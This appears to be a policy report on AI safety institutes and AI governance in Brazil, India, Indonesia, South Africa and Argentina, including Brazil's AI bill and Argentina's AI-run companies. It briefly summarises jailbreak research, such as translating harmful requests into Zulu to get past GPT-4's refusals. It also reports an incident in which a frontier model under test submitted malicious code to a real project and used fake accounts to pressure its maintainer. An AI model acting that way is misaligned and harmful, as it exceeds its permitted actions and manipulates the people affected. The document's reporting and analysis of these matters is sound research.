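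Argentina had no AI safety institute at the end of 2025. The closest equivalent was a programme on transparency and personal data in AI, which the country's data-protection agency started in 2023.

| Country | Body | Planned money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Part of ₹20.46 crore over five years | Announced in January 2025; works through partner institutions |
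| Brazil | National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | R$40 million | Planned; government announced a transparency structure in August 2026 |
| South Africa | AI Safety Institute | None | Proposed in a draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 |
| Indonesia | None known | None known | Regulation on AI safety and security in preparation in September 2025 |
| Argentina | None | None | No institute by the end of 2025 |

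### The international network and its language tests

Safety institutes have had an international network since November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members at that time were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the five countries belonged, although India had signed the 2024 Seoul ministerial statement, which backed cooperation between institutes. Kenya's membership shows that a lower-middle-income country without a frontier lab can join.

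The network's most relevant work for these countries is a ten-language test that Singapore's institute led and published in 2025. Members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

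The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also compared human reviewers with a language model that graded the answers automatically. The two didn't always agree, and how much they agreed varied by language. This makes it harder for a small institute to rely on automatic grading, which is the obvious way to avoid those eight weeks of reading. The members also found they needed translations that fit the local culture, since a literal translation of an American request may make little sense elsewhere.

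Telugu is a major Indian language, and Malay is close to Indonesian. The test did not include Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish, Javanese or isiZulu. The choice of languages mostly followed the network's membership, so countries outside it can't count on their languages being covered. A later joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

### Would these institutes duplicate richer ones?

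One argument against building more institutes is that they would repeat work done elsewhere. Most people in these countries use the same few foreign models, which Britain and the United States already test with far more money and better access. A model that can find an original way into a company network in London can also do so in Mumbai. An Indian cyber range would take scarce engineers years of work, and the government might learn only what it could read in a British report.

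This argument is persuasive for dangerous abilities, but much less so for safeguards, which can fail in one language and hold in another. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of them in English and about half in Zulu. Developers have improved their safeguards much since then, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Still, they show that a weakness in Zulu was a problem for everyone, because an attacker anywhere could exploit it with a translation program.

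The study also supports the sceptics' case a little. Its researchers worked at an American university and used machine translation, so finding the flaw didn't require a South African institute. But someone had to think to look for it, and machine translation is a poor guide to how people in Durban phrase a question about medicine or debt.

Bias is harder to study from abroad. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of the testing company AiEnsured, says in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that tests for India need to reflect regional accents, caste, religion and class as well as language. His company would benefit from more testing, but independent evidence supports his point. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review gave 105 fill-in-the-blank sentences about caste to GPT-5, which chose the stereotyped answer about three-quarters of the time. The test required only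 public access to the model, so India's institute could have run it on the day GPT-5 came out.

Foreign institutes are also unlikely to test the models that local developers adapt. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. A British test of Llama therefore doesn't show whether Sahabat-AI or Latam-GPT is safe. It also doesn't cover the Indian payment system or Brazilian benefits office that a model is connected to. These systems serve millions of people, and the governments that run them can give their own testers access without asking a foreign lab.

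The evidence supports a division of labour in which a small institute leaves most testing for dangerous abilities to Britain and the United States, but keeps two or three specialists who can read the results critically and explain them to ministers. It should spend the rest of its budget on local languages, adapted models and public services, and repeat its tests whenever a widely used model changes. India's safety budget might just cover this if another budget funded the research grants.

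Neighbours could share some of the cost. Mohanty proposes a common collection of South Asian language data and joint safety research for places with few resources. India could use the same Bengali tests as Bangladesh and the same Tamil tests as Sri Lanka. Good tests might also help an institute get better access to models. Labs want to sell in Hindi and Portuguese but have few staff who can tell a dangerous answer from a clumsy one in either language, so an institute could offer its tests in return for a few weeks with the next model before its release.

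## What would Brazil's general AI law require?

A safety institute can test and advise, but only a law can force a company to open its records or switch off a harmful system. Brazil has come closer to a general AI law than the other four countries. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, and the Senate passed a heavily revised version on 10 December 2024. As of early December 2026, the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had apparently not yet voted on the bill, so it was not yet law.

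The bill is risk-based, so duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the senator in charge of drafting), presented the consolidated text in *Complementação de Voto* a week before the vote. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists two later changes. Senators reworded the article on a public database of high-risk systems. They also left to separate legislation any rules on online content that could affect free speech, including rules on AI that moderates or recommends posts.

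### Banned and high-risk uses

The bill does not cover private, non-commercial use, systems made and used only for national defence, or research and testing before a system reaches the market. It also exempts firms that only store or carry data, but doesn't mention those that rent out AI chips. It bans:

- AI meant to push people into harmful behaviour or to exploit their vulnerabilities;
- judging from people's personality or past behaviour whether they are likely to commit a crime;
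- AI meant to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material;
- universal "social scores" that the state uses unfairly to decide who gets services;
- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action;
- live biometric identification at a distance in public places, such as facial recognition, with four exceptions.

Exceptions narrow some of these bans. Police could still use live facial recognition to investigate crimes with a judge's permission, to find missing people, to catch someone committing a serious crime, and to recapture fugitives or carry out warrants. A city with thousands of outstanding warrants could use the last exception to justify running facial recognition all day. The European Union's AI Act normally requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use in advance. The weapons ban could hardly affect the armed forces, since the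 bill exempts systems made only for defence.

The bill bans crime prediction, but it also classifies predicting offences from profiles of individuals during official investigations as a high-risk use, which would be legal under conditions. A court would probably have to settle which rule applies.

The high-risk list has 12 entries, including safety systems in power and water networks, student admissions, hiring and firing, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, court work, emotion recognition and border control. Systems that do only a narrow procedural task are exempt. Regulators could add other uses after consulting the public and studying the likely effects. Gomes removed internet platforms from the list in the final week, calling the category too generic and citing freedom of expression.

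### Rights, assessments and incident reports

Everyone who deals with an AI system would have the right to know they are dealing with one, to have their personal data protected and to be free from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review it.

The bill's requirements for companies became less strict as it moved through the Senate. The original version, available in English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), gave companies 15 days to provide an explanation, with one extension. The later text requires only a "reasonable" time and leaves the details to the regulator. The original also required every supplier to assess its system's level of risk before release. The assessment is now voluntary for most systems, although a regulator can count it in a company's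 favour when considering a fine.

A full impact assessment remains compulsory for high-risk uses. Before launch, the company has to weigh the risks and benefits for people's fundamental rights, describe how it will reduce the risks and judge whether those measures work. It must repeat the assessment when the system changes significantly. The conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets.

Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the regulator for their sector. These include threats to life, failures of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and grave violations of fundamental rights or the democratic process. But the duty applies only once the regulator has set a deadline and defined "serious", so a slow regulator could delay it for years.

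### A bank that scores loans with a foreign model

Suppose a bank in São Paulo pays an American lab for access to a general-purpose model and uses it to score loan applications. The lab is the developer because it puts the model on the market under its own name, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the model for its own benefit.

The bank may also have a developer's duties. The bill imposes them on a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose, and turning a general assistant into a credit scorer arguably changes its purpose. Several senators wanted to drop the reference to purpose, but Gomes refused, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. That seems right here, since a model that is harmless when drafting emails could still produce biased credit scores.

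It is less clear whether loan scoring is high-risk. The 2023 version listed credit rating by name, as the EU's AI Act does, but Gomes's text doesn't. It covers access to private services "considered essential", and the financial regulator, presumably Brazil's central bank, would have to decide whether a loan qualifies. The case is stronger for a mortgage than for a higher credit-card limit.

If the central bank decided that it was, the main duties would be as follows.

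| Stage | Bank | Foreign lab |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess the impact on applicants' rights, test for accuracy and bias, record how staff supervise the system | Test the model's safety, keep records, give the bank the information it needs |
| After a refusal | Explain the decision free of charge in plain language and offer human review | Help the bank interpret the result, within the limits of trade secrecy |
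| After a serious failure | Report it to the central bank and help to limit the harm | Report what it knows and cooperate |

The explanation would be the hardest part, because a language model can give a fluent reason for a loan refusal that has little to do with what determined the score. The bank would be safer using the model to extract facts from documents and calculating the score with a simpler formula that its staff can check.

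If loan scoring were not classified as high-risk, applicants would still have the general rights. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, including credit decisions, but doesn't guarantee that a human will do the review.

### Liability and fines

An applicant whom the system wrongly refused could sue the bank under Brazil's consumer code, which generally makes companies liable for defective services without proof of fault. Outside consumer cases, the civil code would apply, and judges would consider how autonomous and risky the system was. Under either code, a judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim was at a clear disadvantage or if the system's workings made proof excessively difficult. This is one of the bill's most useful provisions, because few borrowers could afford an expert to examine a foreign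 model.

Regulators could issue warnings, suspend a system or impose fines. Gomes's text mentions limits of R$50 million (about $10 million) per violation and 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, but it is unclear how the two limits combine. For a bank with R$100 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is either R$50 million or R$2 billion, depending on the reading. The EU can fine companies up to 7% of worldwide revenue for banned uses. For a lab that sells little in Brazil, losing access to the market would be a bigger threat than a fine based on its Brazilian sales.

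The bans and the rules for general-purpose models would apply 180 days after publication, but the article on penalties would apply only after 730 days. For about 18 months in between, people could go to court over a banned use, but regulators couldn't fine anyone under the new law.

### What would frontier labs have to do?

Developers of general-purpose and generative models would have to assess their likely risks, including "systemic risk". The bill defines this as potential harm from such a model with a significant impact on individual and social rights. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer has to do several things before releasing it commercially:

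- describe the model and document the tests used to find and manage foreseeable risks;
- record the risks it couldn't remove;
- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data;
- limit energy use and write clear instructions for the companies that build on the model.

These duties apply to open-weight models too. Developers that offer API access must also cooperate with their customers to reduce risks, which would help the bank in São Paulo.

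The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Brazil's planned supercomputer would need almost three months to perform that many, so most models that Brazil could train itself would fall below the EU's threshold. Brazil's bill has no such threshold. This avoids tying the law to a number that may soon be out of date, but a developer can't know in advance whether its model is covered.

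The bill is weak on the dangers that most concern frontier safety researchers. It doesn't specifically require tests of a model's skill in cyberattacks or biology, protection of its weights against theft, or plans for responding to a loss of control over an autonomous system. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice address all of these for the most capable models. A Brazilian regulator could interpret "foreseeable risks" to cover these dangers, and it could accredit outside institutions, such as Brazil's planned transparency centre, to obtain data for audits.

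### Payment for training data

Commercial developers would have to pay for the copyrighted works they use in training and publish a summary of them. Copyright owners could negotiate individually or through collecting societies, and could refuse permission. The payment would depend partly on the developer's size and on how far the model's output competes with the original work. Universities, libraries, museums and other research bodies could use works without paying if they had lawful access and no commercial aim.

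This differs clearly from EU law, which generally allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner opts out, and doesn't require payment for it. Foreign creators who live abroad would be paid only if their own country gave Brazilians equivalent protection.

Musicians, writers and publishers argue that AI companies earn money from their work and then compete with them. Opponents reply that developers will train elsewhere or leave out Brazilian material, which would make models worse at Portuguese. One senator proposed removing copyright from the bill because the subject was too complex for a general AI law. Gomes adjusted the rules but kept the payment.

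The creators' case is fair, but the rule might be hardest on local firms. A start-up in Recife can't easily avoid it, while a lab that trained its model in Texas could dispute whether Brazilian copyright law applies. The bill partly addresses this for models with systemic risk by making compliance with the copyright chapter a condition of commercial release, but that would help only if the regulator were willing to keep a popular model out of Brazil.

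### The regulators and the second bill

The bill would create a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate it, set general rules and supervise any activity without its own regulator, such as most hiring. Existing regulators would handle AI in their sectors, and their technical rules would take priority there. A council would help the regulators cooperate, and a committee of scientists would advise them.

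Relying on sector regulators avoids building a large new agency and lets people who understand banks oversee loan scoring. But a company working in health, insurance and employment could face three regulators with different lists of high-risk uses. ANPD would publish a combined list but have no authority over the other regulators.

In December 2025 President Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill to create the system. The main reason is that under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new duties, and signing a bill that someone else proposed doesn't fix the defect. Pacheco's bill came from a senator, so a company facing a fine could have argued that ANPD had no valid power to impose it. The companion bill removes that argument if Congress passes both bills.

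### Who wants the bill changed?

Brasil de Fato attributed a failed attempt to hold the Senate vote to lobbying by technology firms and the industry confederation CNI, and to resistance from the right. It later reported that the bill had attracted almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Some senators wanted to limit the duties on general-purpose models to high-risk uses. Gomes rejected this because the main duties already applied only to models with systemic risk.

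Companies don't object to everything in the bill. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, praised its emphasis on human supervision. The more serious complaint, made in an article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), is that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less so. The loan example supports this, since a bank couldn't tell from the text whether it was running a high-risk system. But some of that vagueness came from making the bill lighter. Removing the credit-rating entry relieved banks of a burden but also left them unsure how their systems would be classified.

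Those who put rights first wanted stronger protections. Senators from Lula's Workers' Party proposed guaranteeing human review when software disciplines or dismisses workers. Gomes rejected the amendments, but the high-risk rules already cover dismissal and provide for human review. The senators also failed to have platforms that attract children classified as high-risk. This matters less now that Brazil has a separate law, passed in 2025, on protecting children online. The broad exceptions for facial recognition are a bigger concern, because a wrong match can get an innocent person jailed before anyone reviews it.

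The government wants an AI law and a regulator, but also a domestic AI industry. The bill serves both aims by requiring regulators to create simpler rules for national innovation, public-interest projects and open formats. Foreign companies could reasonably complain if these rules excused Brazilian rivals from safety duties that foreign companies still had to meet.

### Why hasn't the Chamber voted?

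The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. A special committee took it up, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) set out three stages: hearings, a report and a vote. The committee finished the hearings. It held 12 between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital-rights group that also submitted its own proposals.

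Ribeiro's report was still unfinished on 9 June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that Motta also mentioned a blocked agenda and the need to talk to the Senate. If the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes and restore its own text. Deputies therefore had little reason to fight over amendments before reaching a deal with the Senate.

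TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that a committee had approved a narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers, with rules on transparency, human review, data deletion and audits for discrimination. In July, Congress postponed the main bill until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had to follow the electoral court's strict AI rules during the campaign.

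Voters re-elected Lula but chose a conservative Congress. The companion bill therefore keeps its sponsor, and Lula can veto parts of a weakened law, though an absolute majority in both houses can override him. The new Congress will probably be less willing to accept anything that resembles control of online speech, and more open to industry's objections about cost and copyright.

The bill could still pass, because support for it has never followed party lines closely. Gomes belongs to the party of Lula's main rival, former president Jair Bolsonaro, and Ribeiro to another conservative party. Only four senators recorded votes against the bill in 2024. The outgoing Chamber has also shown it can still pass technology laws. On 17 November 2026, Motta postponed a vote on a government bill on competition in digital markets (Bahia Notícias, *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a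 regulação*). By 4 December he was celebrating the approval of a digital-markets bill, presumably the same one (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

Time is a bigger problem, because the new Congress takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, the special committee ceases to exist when the current Congress ends. The bill survives because it came from the Senate, but somebody may have to start the report again. Two-thirds of the Senate's seats were up for election in October 2026, so a deal with the current senators may not last. If the law were published in mid-2027, the duties on high-risk systems would begin in mid-2029, after Brazil's current AI plan has ended.

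## How do India, Indonesia, South Africa and Argentina govern AI without a general law?

Brazil's bill would put most duties for AI developers and users in one statute. India, Indonesia, South Africa and Argentina have no such statute, so companies that use AI there must work out which older laws apply to them. Each government has supplemented those laws or tried to.

| Country | Main instrument | Who enforces or runs it | What it covers | Latest clear status |
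|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Voluntary guidelines, backed by existing laws | Electronics ministry, sector regulators, courts | All uses of AI in principle; online content, personal data and finance in practice | Guidelines issued in November 2025; rules on AI-generated media in force since February 2026 |
| Indonesia | Draft Presidential Regulation on an AI roadmap and ethics | Ministries, with a task force to coordinate them | Mainly the government's own adoption of AI in 2026–2029 | Drafting complete on 27 July 2026; no confirmed signature |
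| South Africa | Existing laws | Data, credit and other regulators, courts | Personal data, lending, discrimination | Laws in force; draft AI policy withdrawn in 2026 |
| Argentina | Existing laws and a company-law bill | Courts, data-protection agency | The bill covers companies that run on AI | Still a bill on 27 September 2026 |

### India: voluntary principles and older laws

India's AI governance guidelines are advice, so no company breaks the law by ignoring them. They rest on seven principles, or "sutras", which the drafting committee took from an August 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank:

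1. Trust is the foundation. AI won't spread widely unless people trust the technology, the companies behind it and the institutions that supervise them.
2. People first. Humans should keep meaningful control of AI systems wherever possible.
3. Innovation over restraint. "All other things being equal", responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
4. Fairness and equity. Developers should design and evaluate systems to avoid bias, particularly against marginalised communities.
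5. Accountability. Responsibility depends on what each company does, the risk of harm and the care expected of it.
6. Understandable by design. Users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as that is technically feasible.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability. Systems should detect anomalies early, and developers should favour smaller models that use fewer resources.

The third principle attracts the most attention, but it settles very little because it applies only when other things are equal. People usually propose restraint because they are not, for example when a diagnostic tool works worse for one group of patients.

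The guidelines also recommend creating an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across the government and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group. Neither is meant to license models or hear complaints. In February 2026 the government's summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, still listed setting up these bodies as a short-term task, along with reviewing gaps in the law and developing a way to classify AI risks that suits India. Amending existing laws is a medium-term task, and writing new laws for emerging risks is a long-term one.

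The government acknowledges the main weaknesses of this approach in the same summary. Voluntary frameworks can't be enforced, it is unclear how developers, deployers and users share liability, and people often lack an effective way to complain.

#### Where the legal force comes from

Under India's Information Technology Act of 2000, online platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, provided they follow the electronics ministry's rules. The ministry tightened those rules in February 2026 to deal with deepfakes. Services that let people create or share realistic synthetic audio, images or video must ensure it carries a label and, where feasible, embedded data about its origin. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is AI-generated and take steps to check the answer. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove illegal material when a court or an authorised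 official orders them to.

The shorter deadline helps victims of fake videos, which can spread nationwide within hours. It also leaves a platform little time to check whether an order is lawful or a video is satire, so its safest choice is to delete the video before checking.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to personal data that companies put into AI systems. The government issued rules under the Act in November 2025, but most of the duties are due to take effect in May 2027. From then, a Data Protection Board could fine a company up to ₹250 crore (about $27 million). The Act does not cover data that people make public themselves, so it does little to stop a lab from training a model on their public posts.

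Financial regulators can act faster because they already license and inspect the companies they supervise. In February 2025 India's securities regulator made the firms it regulates responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, including tools they buy from other companies. A stockbroker is therefore responsible for bad advice from its chatbot even if an American lab built it. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers misleading advertisements and defective services generally, so it also applies to companies that exaggerate what their AI can do.

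Governing AI through older laws can tempt officials to claim powers those laws may not give them. On 1 March 2024, India's electronics ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering undertested AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to demand this, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. An AI statute would at least have defined which authorities could impose which requirements.

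In India, employers that use AI to reject job applicants have no regulator comparable to those that supervise brokers and banks. Frontier labs also don't have to test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them there. India's guidelines recommend mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems, but only a law or a regulator's order could make that oversight binding.

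### Indonesia: a roadmap for ministries

In June 2026, Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, called for rules specific to AI, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). The government has chosen to start with a planned Presidential Regulation, which is quicker to issue than a law. The regulation will rank below a law, and it can't contradict one or create criminal penalties, so it is better suited to directing ministries than to punishing companies.

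*Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) reported that Indonesia's draft sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI from 2026 to 2029, especially in the president's priority programmes. The largest of these is a $15 billion free-meals programme. Thousands of children fell ill from its food in 2025, so a system that picked out risky kitchens for inspection could do a lot of good. But if it wrongly rated a kitchen as safe, inspectors might not visit until after the next outbreak.

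Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the Indonesian law firm Anggraeni and Partners, describe other uses of AI in a "Fast Track" programme, including predicting food prices, detecting hoaxes and screening people for tuberculosis. A National AI Coordination Task Force under the digital minister would monitor progress, resolve overlaps between ministries and align technical standards. Academics, industry associations and civil society would take part. Investors would have to include plans to develop local talent in every strategic investment.

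#### Risk tiers and human oversight

The draft appears to say much more about using AI than about restricting it. Fitrianggraeni and Putri mention an emphasis on security and "human-centered AI", but their summary includes no risk tiers, no banned uses and no specific duty to have a person check a system's decisions. The ethics rules may contain some of these. Without risk tiers, a ministry could face the same requirements, or none at all, for a hoax detector and a medical test.

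Tuberculosis screening shows why human oversight needs more detail than a general principle provides. Suppose a ministry screens a million people, 4,000 of whom have the disease, using a tool that correctly classifies 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. The tool would find 3,600 cases, miss 400 and wrongly flag 99,600 healthy people, about 28 for every case it found. A rule that only required a human to review the result would leave clinics with more than 100,000 people to test again. A useful rule would set the acceptable number of missed cases, fund the follow-up tests and specify who can stop the programme if the tool performs worse than expected.

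#### Has the president signed it?

On 17 July 2026, Indonesia's government was still preparing the AI roadmap and ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). Ten days later, the digital ministry announced that drafting was complete. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists this as the latest step and classes the regulation as under deliberation. It is unclear whether President Prabowo Subianto has signed it since.

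Disagreement over whether a decree is the right instrument would continue even after it was signed. In September, the Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called relying solely on executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology. That seems right for private companies, whose duties would be more secure in a law because a later president couldn't replace it alone. The argument is less convincing for the government's own use of AI, which a president can control directly.

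Until then, companies mainly have to follow Indonesia's electronic transactions law and its Personal Data Protection Law of 2022. The data law is the stricter of the two for AI. It lets people object to fully automated decisions that have legal or other significant effects, and it allows fines of up to 2% of a company's yearly revenue. The law also calls for a dedicated data-protection agency, but the government had not set one up by the end of 2025. In late October 2026, the deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, stressed the need for robust AI risk mitigation in finance and health care, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

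### South Africa: several regulators and no policy

South Africa's draft AI policy mattered because it proposed who would supervise AI. It was not a law, so withdrawing it removed no legal protection.

The draft would have divided AI regulation among several existing regulators, each in its own sector, rather than giving it to a single AI regulator. If a medical insurer used a chatbot to decide which treatments to pay for, the Council for Medical Schemes would review the coverage decisions, and the Information Regulator, which enforces data-protection law, would review how the company used patients' records. If the chatbot also diagnosed illnesses, the health-products regulator might treat it as a medical device.

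Regulators that know their own industries could disagree, as under Brazil's bill, and each might leave difficult cases to the others. The proposed AI commission would presumably have helped settle such disputes, and the ombudsperson would have given people one place to complain. But the draft's five new institutions would have cancelled much of the saving from using existing regulators. A cheaper version could start with a written agreement on which regulator takes which cases.

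An approved policy could have set goals for departments, but regulators would still have needed legislation to gain new powers, such as fining companies for conduct that was previously legal.

South Africa's most relevant law in force is the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), which companies have had to follow since July 2021. It generally bars companies from making important decisions about people solely by automated profiling, such as profiling of their creditworthiness. Contracts are an exception, but a company that refuses a person's request must let them respond and explain enough of the logic behind the decision for them to do so. The Information Regulator can fine offenders up to 10 million rand (about $550,000).

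POPIA's main weakness is that its rule on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by software. A company could argue that the rule doesn't apply because an employee approves each decision, even if that employee approves hundreds a day and never disagrees with the software. The maximum fine is also small for a large bank. Other general laws, including those on consumer protection, cybercrime, credit and equality, fill some of the gaps.

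### Argentina: unregulated AI and companies without staff

President Milei has made the absence of AI regulation a selling point for Argentina. In June 2026, Milei and the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote in the Financial Times that they would keep AI "unregulated" and create a legal category for companies run entirely by AI agents or robots. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) reports their main argument, a comparison with the Dutch East India Company of 1602. In their account, limited liability let investors fund risky voyages without staking everything they owned, and this "unleashed capitalism's full potential". They think AI-run companies now need an equivalent legal form to experiment with. The offer also includes low taxes.

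Although Argentina's government has promised not to regulate AI, a company that uses AI there still has to follow the laws on personal data, consumers, discrimination and crime. Alejandro Ramírez, the head of the national company registry, told senators that the company-law reform would leave the existing rules on civil and criminal liability unchanged, according to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*.

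#### Who would own, represent and answer for the company?

Milei's phrase "non-human corporation" is more dramatic than the bill's treatment of the idea. The government sent Congress a complete replacement for the 1972 companies law, and only a small part of the bill covers automation. Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* reports that Sturzenegger distinguished two forms.

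The first is the "Automated" company. The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines it as a company of any type that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources to run day to day. It must declare this in its statutes and include "Automated" in its name. The second is a decentralised autonomous company, modelled on organisations known as DAOs. Its members hold digital tokens, and software on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep) carries out its rules.

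| Question | Automated company | Decentralised autonomous company |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | One or more members, who can be people or other companies | Token holders, whose identities the company must verify |
| Who represents it? | In a corporation, normally the chair of the board | Human administrators |
| Who answers for harm? | The company, with its own assets; members normally lose only what they agreed to invest | The company, with its own assets; administrators for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers or breaking the law |

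Under the draft's first article, a company exists when one or more persons agree to contribute to it, and another article requires their details. A member can be another company, so there might be several companies between it and the nearest human member. Nothing in these articles lets software own shares in its own name. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) goes further than this text, saying AI agents could own a company with no shareholders at all.

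Under the draft bill, the company is the legal person, as companies already are, contrary to news reports that the bill gives AI legal personality. The AI agent is a tool the company uses, even if no employee uses it on the company's behalf.

The Next Web is right that the bill keeps several humans in place. The decentralised form also needs a human promoter, who is fully liable for obligations from the founding stage, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The Automated company must have at least one director, but the articles on how shareholders choose directors don't say that a director must be human. An AI agent is not a person in Argentine law, so it presumably couldn't be a director. But one human could perhaps sit on the boards of hundreds of Automated companies while knowing almost nothing about what any of them did.

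#### What happens when the company can't pay?

The bill makes an Automated company liable with its own assets for harm that its AI systems cause. This rule is useful because the company couldn't avoid liability by arguing that an agent had acted on its own.

The company may not have many assets. Suppose an Automated company with $20,000 runs an investment service, and its agent loses $1 million of customers' money by breaking the agreed terms. The customers would get back at most two cents for each dollar they lost. The article on automation sets no minimum capital and requires no insurance.

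A court could make the owners pay if they used the company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate other people's rights. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the owners meant to defraud anyone, so the bill protects them better than some of its critics suggest. However, courts would have to apply the exception narrowly and only to the case before them. An owner who honestly trusted a bad system, and put little money into the company, might well keep the profits from earlier years.

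Ordinary companies can run out of money too, but automation makes the problem worse because an owner could cheaply set up many companies with no staff who might refuse an order or report a crime. Other parts of the bill would make such companies harder to monitor. They could have an electronic address instead of an office, and their public files would contain no accounting or financial information. Registries also couldn't add their own conditions. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a note by the law firm Marval, links this change to the greater role of companies' own statutes.

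#### The case for and against

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap company law is supposed to prevent. He also used the Dutch comparison as a counterargument, noting that the East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

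Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named entity to pursue. This is reasonable, since people can already set AI agents to trade or sell services online, and a victim who finds only an anonymous account has nobody to sue. Registration would help if the people who run anonymous agents registered. Fraudsters would have little reason to, so the category might mostly contain businesses that were already easy to find.

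Suleyman's objection has less force against the bill's text, which doesn't give agents any rights. Harari's is harder to answer, because a human director may avoid fraud for fear of prison and an AI agent has no such fear. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* asks who pays or goes to prison if an AI commits fraud or bankrupts the company. Legal analysts cited by The Next Web say a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain responsible for what it does. In a criminal case, though, prosecutors would normally have to show what that director knew or intended. Diario Judicial (2026), a legal news site, says the most delicate part of the bill is how courts would attribute intent and responsibility, and handle proof, when a business has no human operators.

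Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. An incident in July 2026 gives some reason to think they might be. A frontier model under test in Britain submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Human employees also do such things, but an employer can usually expect a colleague to notice.

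Mandatory insurance could answer much of the objection while still allowing Automated companies. If a company had to insure itself for the harm it could plausibly cause, victims would get paid and insurers would have a reason to inspect the AI system before covering it. Argentina already requires drivers to carry this kind of insurance, though Milei's government might consider the requirement for Automated companies to be regulation.

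#### Progress in Congress

Argentina's government submitted the bill on 29 May 2026, and the Senate's general legislation committee opened the debate on 24 June. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that senators raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The debate then stalled until the government's allies revived it in committee on 11 August, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026). The bill had not become law by 27 September, when *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) reported experts' fears that Argentina would become a laboratory for "artificial impunity". There is no clear sign that either house has voted on it since.

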